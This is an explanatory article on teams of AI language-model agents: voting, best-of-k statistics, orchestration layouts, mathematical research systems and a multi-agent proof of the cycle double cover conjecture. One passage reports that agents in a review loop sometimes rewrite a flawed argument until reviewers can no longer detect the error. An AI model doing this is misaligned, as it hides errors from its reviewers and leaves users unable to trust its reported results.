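# Teams of language-model agents for hard reasoning problems

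## What is a team of language-model agents, and what could it replace?

A team of language-model agents is a group of running copies of an AI language model that work on one problem together and exchange information as they go. Teams so far have ranged from two members to about 10,000. Developers use them for long web searches, programming and mathematics. They appeal partly because anyone with access to a model can start ten more copies of it within minutes, whereas training a better model takes a laboratory a great deal of time and money. If enough copies could do the work of a better model, anyone who could pay for them could solve harder problems.

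### Model, agent and team

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a problem small enough to check by hand. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there in total? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which with the diamonds makes 595 gems.

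A *model* is one trained neural network that reads and writes text. The network is a very large formula containing billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts until the output fits the training text. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the text of the gem problem and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a line such as "175 − 35 = 140" appears one token at a time. The pick is usually partly random, so one run may end in 595 and another run of the same model in 225. Without that randomness, a second copy with the same instructions would repeat the first.

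The *context* is the text that the model can process at one time, including the problem, the model's work so far and anything else the software has added. Its length is limited to 256,000 tokens for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to AlternativeTo's *Chinese AI model Kimi k2.5 launches with parallel agent swarm*. The gem problem takes up a few dozen tokens, but a survey of a hundred companies can fill the whole context. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, says that the system then has to summarise older material to make room, and later reasoning gets worse.

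Every token the model writes requires another run of the network. *Inference compute* is all the computation used to produce an answer, as opposed to train the model. Customers usually pay for it by the token. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of three models, lists $30 per million output tokens for the flagship, Sol, and $6 for the cheapest, Luna.

An *agent* is a running copy of a model that has its own context, works in a loop and can use tools. A tool is a program, such as a web search or a code interpreter, that the model can call by writing a request. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. In each round, the model reads the history of the work so far and chooses an action, the environment returns a result, and the software adds both to the history. On the gem problem, an agent might write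 a one-line program that adds 175, 140 and 280, get 595 back, and stop. Each agent has one such history, so an agent that repeatedly rereads and corrects its own solution is still a single agent.

The software around the agents is the *harness*. It supplies the tools, controls what stays in the context, carries messages and ends the run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness matters, using puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once the whole exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with this harness. With one that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Comparing a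 team with a single agent therefore also means comparing two harnesses, and a poor one on either side can determine the result.

Two agents working on the gem problem are *independent agents* if neither sees the other's work, and the harness merely collects their two answers. If they exchange information, they are a *team*. In Du and colleagues' example, one agent treats the number of rubies as an unknown, tries values and settles on 225 gems, while the other gets 595. Each then reads the other's solution. The agent that was wrong corrects the number of rubies to 140, but subtracts 35 again when it counts the emeralds, and answers 560. After one more exchange, both agents answer 595.

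Larger teams often have an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. It would have little to do here, since an agent must count the rubies before the emeralds. A second agent can do little more than attempt the problem again or check the first agent's work.

### Three ways to get a better answer

Someone who is unhappy with a model's answers can get a better model, let one agent think longer, or run more agents.

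Developers can improve a model by changing its network or its training. The network of Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and 384 specialised parts, or "experts". It uses only eight experts for each token, so each token needs a fraction of the computation that the full size would suggest. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a more than tenfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct outputs. The developer pays for these changes before anyone uses the model, and every later answer benefits from them.

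A model "thinks" longer by writing more intermediate reasoning before it answers. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, because each step builds on the one before. For example, a model might work out the number of rubies, then the number of emeralds, add them up, reread the question and correct its answer. Some models learn during training to decide when to stop. Longer thinking takes more time and fills the context. It can also carry an early mistake, such as a guess at the number of rubies, through many later steps.

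The survey calls running more agents parallel scaling. It succeeds only if at least one attempt is right and the system picks that attempt out. The simplest way to pick is by vote. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a vote among many independent attempts works when *p* is above one half, and it can work when *p* is well below that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of *p* = 0.3, where voting still finds the right answer as long as the wrong answers scatter. Suppose 30% of runs end in 595 and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 7% of the votes, so 595 wins. But if a tempting misreading leads 40% of runs to 560, then 560 wins, and adding voters makes that outcome more certain.

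GPT‑5.6 customers can buy all three. They can choose Luna, Terra (the mid-priced option) or Sol, raise the thinking effort as far as "max", or switch to "ultra", which by default coordinates four agents in parallel. Some products combine these approaches. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that produces many ideas at once, revises and combines them, and has extra thinking time. If such a product does better than the plain model, the improvement alone does not show which approach was responsible.

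Training can also improve a team. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models that had learned to coordinate would replace hand-written roles for agents. Moonshot's system appeared five months later. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the company trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the sub-agents, which carry out its assignments, unchanged. Such a team beats a single agent partly because it has more agents and partly because its orchestrator is better trained.

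The word "architecture" adds to the confusion because it can refer to the design of the network or the design of the system around it. When engineers call Kimi K2.5 a mixture-of-experts architecture, they mean the 384 parts inside the network. When Moonshot calls Agent Swarm a "horizontal scaling" architecture, it means an orchestrator with many sub-agents, each running a network that has its own architecture. Kim and colleagues use the word only in the system sense, and their five architectures are a single agent and four ways of connecting several agents. A report that "a new architecture" solved a problem could therefore describe a new kind of network or an old network in a new arrangement, which outsiders can copy without training anything.

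### From voting to swarms

This line of work began with voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had one model solve each problem 40 times independently and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about the gems. Du and colleagues added communication the following year by having copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers over several rounds.

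In both experiments, every copy worked on the same question, whereas the AI research assistants of 2025 divided the question among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several sub-agents with separate contexts, and combines their findings.

That same summer, xAI and Google launched commercial products for hard questions, Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 and Deep Think in August. It is not always clear whether such a product contains a team. Axios (2025), in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, reported that Heavy costs $300 a month and that its agents collaborate. Epoch AI describes them as separate instances that each solve the same task, which would make the product closer to voting. In its own announcement, xAI mentions only "parallel test-time compute" used to weigh several hypotheses at once.

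Teams then grew quickly. Agent Swarm ran up to 100 sub-agents in January 2026 and up to 300 in April. In September, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked together on the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

### The substitution question

Moonshot makes the boldest case for numbers. In its launch essay for Agent Swarm, the company argues that ever larger models face a physical and economic ceiling, and that the way forward is to "scale out" to many agents. Moonshot sells the swarm, and the essay offers no measurement of the ceiling. The idea behind it can nevertheless be put as three claims that evidence could support or refute:

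1. A team solves problems that one agent of the same model cannot solve at any budget.
2. A team of a weaker model matches a stronger model at a bearable cost.
3. The gains continue as the number of agents rises.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a team might solve problems that no single agent can, but stop improving once it has twenty members.

The claim about a single agent is demanding because it must hold "at any budget." Anthropic asked a single agent and a team to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The single agent failed, and the team, which split up the list, succeeded. But Anthropic's teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, and the company found that token use by itself accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on a test of hard web searches.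 The single agent may have failed because it used too few tokens. A fair test is a *compute-matched comparison*, which gives one agent and a team the same total inference compute. A stricter test keeps raising the single agent's budget until its results stop improving.

They might stop early because, as Epoch AI points out, a single agent would need to handle very long contexts well to use all those tokens, and current models do not. Agents in a team each have their own context, but Kim and colleagues note that they must compress their information into messages, and some of it gets lost. A lone agent also loses information when it summarises its own past, and which loss is worse probably depends on the task.

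A team of weaker agents is a practical replacement for a stronger one only if its price is competitive. At GPT‑5.6's launch prices, five Luna agents cost as much as one Sol agent if each writes the same amount, so any additional messages between the Luna agents would make the team more expensive. Anthropic saw a larger gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the older model's token budget, but it's unclear from this result what a tenfold budget would have done.

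A cheap model can sometimes match an expensive one without being part of a team. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna, at a high effort setting, scored 84.0% on a web-search benchmark for $1.33, while the earlier GPT‑5.5 scored 84.4% for $33.27. The comparison does not involve a team, and because Luna belongs to a newer generation, better training probably explains the result.

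Developers have gone from running four agents to running 10,000, but that growth doesn't show how much each additional agent contributes. Moonshot advertised Agent Swarm as 4.5 times faster than a single agent when it had up to 100 sub-agents, and gave the same figure when it had up to 300. The comparison is rough because those are maximum sizes and the timings may come from different tasks. Kim and colleagues ran a more careful test of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement at matched compute. Where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make the results worse.

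## How are the agents organised, and how do they share their work?

Whoever builds a team must decide which agents can message which others, and where they keep their findings. Both choices affect how large the team can grow, because everything an agent reads takes up part of its context.

### Four layouts

Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts by how information travels between agents. Agents would work differently in each layout on Anthropic's task of finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

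| Layout | Messages that pass | The search for board members |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None between agents. A program collects the answers at the end. | Every agent searches the whole list, and the program compares or merges the results. |
| Centralised | The orchestrator sends out assignments, and sub-agents send back results. | Each sub-agent gets ten companies and never hears from the others. |
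| Decentralised | Agents write directly to one another. | The agents settle among themselves who takes which companies. |
| Hybrid | Assignments and results go through the orchestrator, and sub-agents can also write to one another. | The orchestrator hands out the companies, and a sub-agent that finds a useful website tells the rest. |

Du and colleagues' debate about the gems was decentralised, and Anthropic's research system is centralised.

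When agents message each other directly, the amount of text exchanged grows quickly with the size of the team. A team of 64 has 2,016 pairs of agents (64 × 63 ÷ 2), and a team of 10,000 has about 50 million. If each of 64 agents sends every other agent a 500-token message each round, every agent has to read 31,500 tokens per round. That would fill a 256,000-token context in about eight rounds, even if the agent did no work of its own. In a centralised team of 64, only the orchestrator has to read so much.

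An orchestrator can delegate some of that reading to orchestrators beneath it. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for GPT‑5.6's team feature, describes a tree in which a root agent creates sub-agents, which can create their own. The harness offers six actions: create an agent, send a message, assign further work, wait for news, interrupt an agent, and list all the agents with their status. A message sits in the recipient's mailbox and does not by itself start a new round of work. By default, three sub-agents can be active at once, making four agents with the root, as in the "ultra" setting. Developers can raise the limit as far as they like. The tree is a centralised layout repeated at every level if the sub-agents only report upwards, and a hybrid if they also write to one another.

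### One run, step by step

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics and its use on six problems. One concerns the Matryoshka numbers, which begin 1, 2, 10, 72. The first is a(1) = 1, and each later number a(n) is the sum of (k + 1) × a(k) × a(n − k) for k from 1 to n − 1. For example, a(3) = 2 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 1 = 10. The sequence is conjectured to grow like c × n! × n⁴, with c close to 0.0054283.

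A mathematician states the problem to Danus's main agent in ordinary language. The main agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, draws up a plan and can consult GPT‑5.5‑pro, a stronger mathematical model. It then gives each of three to nine workers a direction. One worker might try to prove a lemma (a smaller statement on the way to the main one) while another looks for a counterexample. The workers run on GPT‑5.5. Liu and colleagues set about half of them to a lower effort setting to get some shallower ideas and more variety.

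Each worker works on one claim at a time. When it has a proof, it submits the claim, the proof and a list of the earlier results it used to a *verifier*, the component that judges candidate answers. For each submission, Danus starts a fresh copy of GPT‑5.5 as the verifier, which reads the proof and the results it cites but not the worker's notes. If the verifier finds a gap, the worker repairs the proof and resubmits it. Once the verifier accepts the proof, the harness stores the claim as a "fact" that all workers can use.

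Every one or two hours, the main agent reads the workers' logs and the stored facts, works out where the search is stuck and reassigns workers. For each stalled approach, it must record whether only the method failed or the statement itself now looks false. The search has no fixed number of rounds and ends when the main agent confirms that the target statement, or its refutation, is among the stored facts.

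The main agent then writes a paper from the facts and sends the whole paper back to the verifier, because joining correct facts into prose can introduce mistakes. In a project on families of singular spaces, the first draft garbled a lemma that the workers had proved correctly. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus corrected it.

On the Matryoshka numbers, five workers reached the target in about 90 minutes without mathematical help. They produced 100 facts and proved that the constant lies between 0.00542831750 and 0.00542831848. The final theorem uses 37 of those facts.

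### Where the agents keep their findings

The simplest shared store is a message log, a list that agents add to and read. New entries never overwrite old ones, but the log soon becomes too long to read in full. Danus therefore condenses its logs in stages. It compresses the workers' raw logs into a global memory, the global memory into the main agent's summaries, and those summaries into reports for the mathematician (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). A worker reads only its assignment, the condensed global memory and the facts it looks up.

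A database holds separate records, so an agent can retrieve the few it needs instead of reading everything. Danus's global memory is similar to a database. It stores unproved material, such as plans, examples, failed attempts and dead ends, mainly to stop workers from repeating each other's failures. In the largest of the six projects, it recorded 636 proof attempts and 151 counterexamples.

Proved statements go into a *fact graph*, which links each statement to the smaller ones that its proof uses. In the gem problem from the previous section, the count of 280 emeralds rests on the count of 140 rubies, and the total of 595 rests on both. An agent working on the total could look up the two counts without rereading how another agent arrived at them. If the ruby count later turned out to be wrong, the harness would remove that fact and everything that rests on it, and keep the rest. In one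 of Liu and colleagues' projects, Danus had to withdraw 23 facts because a published source had defined a term wrongly. The main agent cannot add facts, so its strategies enter the proof only after a worker has proved the steps.

Danus's predecessor, Rethlas, kept the whole proof in a single document. Several workers sharing that document would each have had to hold all of it in context, and their edits would have interfered with each other. Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same open problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise the idea of linear independence. Rethlas failed three times. Danus used the same worker and verifier models, ran seven workers for about five days, and solved the problem after mathematicians pointed out that its first solution covered only a weaker version. Danus's fact graph grew to 3,157 facts, of which 664 support the theorem, in chains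 up to 54 steps long.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way Danus organises the models. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from inference compute, since seven workers running for five days probably used far more of it than three Rethlas runs. Liu and colleagues also report that when a solution needed an idea that no single call to the model would propose, adding workers only produced more shallow results. In a project on foliations, which divide a space into layers, Danus stalled on two of five cases until a mathematician suggested a method.

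### Dividing tasks without collisions

In Danus, the main agent hands out the work. Agents can instead pick their own tasks from a shared list, called a task board. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried this first. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) explains why it failed.

All of Cursor's agents had equal status. Each one looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness used a *lock*. An agent had to hold the lock to change the file, and the others had to wait. But agents held the lock too long, crashed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting.

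Cursor then let agents read the file freely, and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. The project went for long periods without progress.

The version that worked has planners, workers and a judge. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes a task without consulting the others. At the end of each cycle, the judge decides whether to continue. If so, the next cycle starts fresh, which keeps agents from drifting away from the goal.

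The workers share their results through a *code repository*, which stores the project's files and a history of every change. Workers can edit separate copies at the same time, and the software combines their edits unless two edits affect the same lines. Cursor added an integrator agent to resolve such conflicts, but removed it because it held up the work and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. In almost a week, the system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. The line count is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work without blocking one another, but only weak evidence of the browser's quality.

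*Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (The Decoder) reports that a later Cursor swarm made 1,000 changes per second, up from about 1,000 per hour. Git, the standard repository software, could not handle that rate. Cursor believes that swarms work more because they divide the context than because agents work in parallel. A lone agent has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current task, whereas a swarm gives the goal to a planner and the task to a worker.

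*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system whose agents communicate through messages and shared files. A mathematician first agrees on a question and a set of goals with a project coordinator agent, which opens one or more "workstreams" for each goal. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which calls on sub-agents to search the literature, write code or prove statements. The agents send instructions and requests for help as messages. They keep their work, including failed attempts, in the shared files, so one workstream can write a program library that another then uses.

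A workstream is finished only when all of its reviewer agents approve its report. These reviewers persist from one round to the next and can argue with the workstream coordinator, whereas Danus's verifier starts afresh each time. The reviews helped the mathematician Marc Lackenby when he gave the system an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. A workstream looking for counterexamples had stopped without an answer when a reviewer noticed a method that might prove the statement true. The workstream changed direction and produced a proof. Another review found a gap in it, which Lackenby knew how to fill.

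Repeated review can also go wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent unable to fix an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewers can no longer detect the error. In other runs, the agents never agree and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. A workstream coordinator that cannot satisfy its reviewers can therefore escalate to the project coordinator, and the system warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems.

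The design seems to help overall. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19%. However, the system ran without the token limit that models usually have when tested.

### The cycle double cover run

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT‑5.6 Sol, in its ultra setting, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. OpenAI also published the full prompt, which shows how the company wanted the agents to organise the search.

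The conjecture is about graphs, which are points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop that passes through no point twice. A square with one diagonal has three cycles: two triangles and the outer square. Each side of the square lies on one triangle and on the outer square, and the diagonal lies on both triangles, so the three cycles cover every edge exactly twice. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has such a collection of cycles. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two, and no cycle can pass through it.

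OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* begins with exact definitions, including awkward cases such as two parallel edges, which count as a cycle of length two. OpenAI told the agents to assume that a proof exists, so they could not just answer that the problem was open. The prompt also listed results that would not count, including proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks of graphs up to a certain size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. The agents could search the web for standard theorems and background, but not for a solution.

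The root agent could run up to 64 agents at once. OpenAI told it to start with many different approaches, without assigning a fixed number of agents to each, and to keep a register that grouped agents by their underlying mathematical idea. If too many agents were working on one idea, the root had to reassign some of them. It also had to keep most agents from learning which approach was the favourite, because they might otherwise all have pursued the same attractive idea and got stuck.

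A famous conjecture is easy to reduce to a neat lemma that turns out to be just as hard, so OpenAI told the root not to treat such a reduction as near success. When a route depended on a missing lemma of that kind, the root had to mark the route as blocked and send agents back to it only if one of them proposed a new mechanism. The root also had to keep several incompatible routes going through multiple rounds, and it could pass ideas between them only after agents had developed each one far enough to expose its weaknesses. In effect, OpenAI asked for agents that would start out working almost independently and become more of a team as the run went on.

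Throughout the run, some agents had to look for errors in every candidate proof. OpenAI gave them a list of likely errors, such as mistaking a loop that repeats an edge for a cycle, creating a new bridge through a simplification, or implicitly assuming a statement equivalent to the conjecture. Agents had to report lemmas, equations or counterexamples, and the root agent had to reject status reports and vague optimism.

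Finally, OpenAI told the model to spend at least eight hours before it considered giving up, and to return only with a complete proof that had survived these attacks. This contradicts an earlier line that allowed it to report its best partial result, but the contradiction made no difference in practice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the system used 64 sub-agents and finished in just under an hour. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort.

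### The proof and its reception

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is three pages long. Mathematicians already knew that, to prove the conjecture, it is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. Work in the 1970s had also shown that if such a graph is bridgeless, one can label each edge with three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels at each point add up to 000. Addition is digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so the labels at one point might be 100, 010 and 110.

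The new step replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label. The three labels above could become the pairs {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110}. Each of these strings appears exactly twice at this point. If the same holds at every point, the edges whose pair contains 000 form separate cycles, and so do the edges for each of the other seven strings. Since every edge has two strings, these cycles cover every edge exactly twice.

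The pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge may not match. To fix this, one can add the same string to all three pairs at a point. Making the pairs match across the whole graph then means solving a system of linear equations. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026), a later exposition, proves the last step, that a solution exists, by contradiction. If there were no solution, some of the equations would add up to 0 = 1. But that total is found by counting the ends of certain edges, and since every edge has two ends, the count is even and the total must be 0.

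Other people soon checked and rewrote the proof. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) cites a version that OpenAI produced in Lean, a formal language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another Lean version, 5,713 lines long, that assumes only three classical theorems. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, simplified the argument so that lecturers could teach it to advanced undergraduates.

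According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the AI's proof "very nice" and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. Bloom suspects that people missed it because the most natural way of labelling the edges does not work. A mathematician who expected to fail might try that labelling and give up when the algebra fails, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. A team can try many variations at once, but one persistent agent might also have found the right one, and we cannot tell from the prompt alone how much the other agents contributed. Bloom also notes that AI companies attempt many open problems and report only the successes, so one quick proof is little evidence of how often such runs succeed.

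Bloom's main criticism is that OpenAI's list of ten references leaves out a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. The core ideas go back at least to that paper, so its omission might lead a reader to conclude that the model invented the whole strategy. Bloom doubts that it did, because such models usually start by searching for and reading every related paper.

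## How far do many independent attempts get?

The 64 agents in the cycle double cover run might have found the proof without communicating, because 64 attempts have more chances to succeed than one. Measuring what communication adds requires knowing how far the same number of independent agents would get.

### The best of k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

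best@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| *p* = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| *p* = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As a rule of thumb, 1/*p* attempts give a 63% chance of success, and nearly five times as many give 99%. The formula counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* attempts is right, so it assumes that the right answer can be identified.

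Experimenters don't know *p*, so they have to estimate best@k from a limited number of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used an estimator from earlier work on code generation. They made *N* attempts at a problem, counted the correct ones, *C*, and worked out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would contain no correct one:

estimated best@k = 1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

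If two of ten attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of those groups miss both correct attempts. The estimated chance that five attempts include a correct one is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the counting method is right on average as long as *k* is no larger than *N*.

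If all *N* attempts at a problem fail, the estimated chance of success per attempt is zero, but the true chance *p* may not be. If *p* = 0.0001, there is still a 37% chance that 10,000 independent attempts all fail.

### Why average success rises slowly

Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If *p* were 0.0002 for every problem, the formula would predict 86%. The actual figure was lower because *p* differs between problems. Gemma had some chance of solving a few and almost no chance of solving the rest.

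Four problems with success chances of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per attempt are enough to show the effect. The average success rate is 19% after ten attempts at each problem, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each problem goes from unlikely to likely to be solved fairly quickly, but needs ten times as many attempts as the one before. The average therefore rises by about 24 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts.

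Brown and colleagues found that such curves often follow a *power law*, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor multiplies the negative logarithm of the average success rate by another fixed factor. This logarithmic quantity is close to the failure rate once most problems are solved. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why the power law appears. They reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data on 128 competition mathematics problems and confirmed that failure on each single problem falls exponentially, as the formula predicts, so the power law appears only in the average across problems.

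If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which equals 1/(*k* + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. A single problem with *p* = 0.5 has a 1 in 512 chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1), the negative logarithm of average success falls like *k*^(−*b*). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. A smaller *b* means more problems have a tiny *p*. With *b* = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts.

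This also explains the exceptions. In another data set, one model succeeded on every task within the permitted number of attempts. Its average improved faster than any power law because no tasks with a tiny *p* held it back. Developers can use the same idea to predict results for a *k* that nobody has tried. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a distribution of *p* to a modest number of attempts and averages the best@k formula over it. The prediction depends on the distribution's assumed shape near zero, where there is the least data.

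If some problems have *p* = 0, the curve levels off below 100%. No model in the Pythia family, which had probably seen little code in training, solved any of Brown and colleagues' programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports a less extreme case, in which GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Going from one run to two added more than five percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it 100 more times on each, and every run failed.

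Those failures don't show whether a problem is impossible or just very unlikely to be solved. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem in which the model gets each step right half the time. Then *p* is 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. With 30 such steps, it would need more than 700 million. Long chains of reasoning make independent attempts much less likely to succeed because each agent has to get every step right by itself.

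A better model can raise *p* on many problems at once. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three easier tiers, more than GPT-5 solved in 32 runs combined. On the hardest tier, though, Pro scored 38%, the same share that ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved between them. Pro is still more practical there because it gives the user one answer instead of ten to choose from.

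### Majority voting

When nothing can check the answers, the harness can take the most common one, but this discards right answers that only a few attempts reach. Brown and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 8B attempt competition mathematics problems, and the share solved at least once (best@k) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When they selected answers by voting or with a model trained to score them, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

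With two possible answers and three voters, the majority is right if at least two voters are, which happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That is 65% for *p* = 0.6 and 35% for *p* = 0.4. As the number of voters grows, accuracy goes to 100% for *p* = 0.6 and to zero for *p* = 0.4, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a bound for *p* above one half, where the majority of *n* votes is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). By this bound, a model with *p* = 0.51 needs 100 times as many votes as one with *p* = 0.6 to guarantee the same accuracy.

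With more than two possible answers, a large vote settles on the model's most common answer, as in the gem problem. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, give two real examples from a fact-checking test with four possible answers. GPT-3.5 answered one question correctly 67% of the time. On the other, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large vote would settle on that wrong answer and a single attempt does better.

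Accuracy on a test that mixes such questions can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model has *p* = 0.85 on half of the questions and *p* = 0.4 on the other half. One attempt per question scores 62.5%. Three votes score 64.6%, because accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly. Seven votes score 63.9%, 101 votes score about 51%, and the limit is 50%, with every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Chen and colleagues saw this rise and fall on the fact-checking test as they went from two calls to 1,000.

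Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) collected at least 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote among 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a lot on a minority of questions. Both models were weak for this test, and the right answer would presumably be the most common one more often with a stronger model.

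Strong agreement among attempts is not a reliable guide to which questions are worth voting on. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and for Llama 28.6%. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted an early answer when eight attempts mostly agreed and otherwise took the full vote. It saved some attempts but did not improve accuracy.

### Copies tend to fail together

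Both the best@k formula and the jury theorem assume independent attempts. Separate runs of one model on one problem are independent if each run makes its own random choices and *p* is the chance of success on that particular problem. The assumption fails when someone uses a model's average success rate on a test as the chance for each problem. If the first attempt fails, the problem is probably one of the harder ones for that model, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too.

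Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, expresses this as a correlation. If *m* is the average of *p* over all problems, the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem is

*ρ* = (average of *p*² − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Two models with the same 70% score can gain very different amounts from repeated attempts. If a model has a 70% chance on every problem, *ρ* = 0, a majority vote over three attempts raises its score to 78%, and best@3 is 97%. If it always solves the same 70% of problems and never solves the rest, *ρ* = 1 and its score stays at 70% however many times it runs. For values of *ρ* in between, the chance that two attempts both fail is (1 − *m*)² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.5, best@2 is 80.5%, compared with 91% for uncorrelated attempts. The same effect flattens the curves of Brown and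 colleagues.

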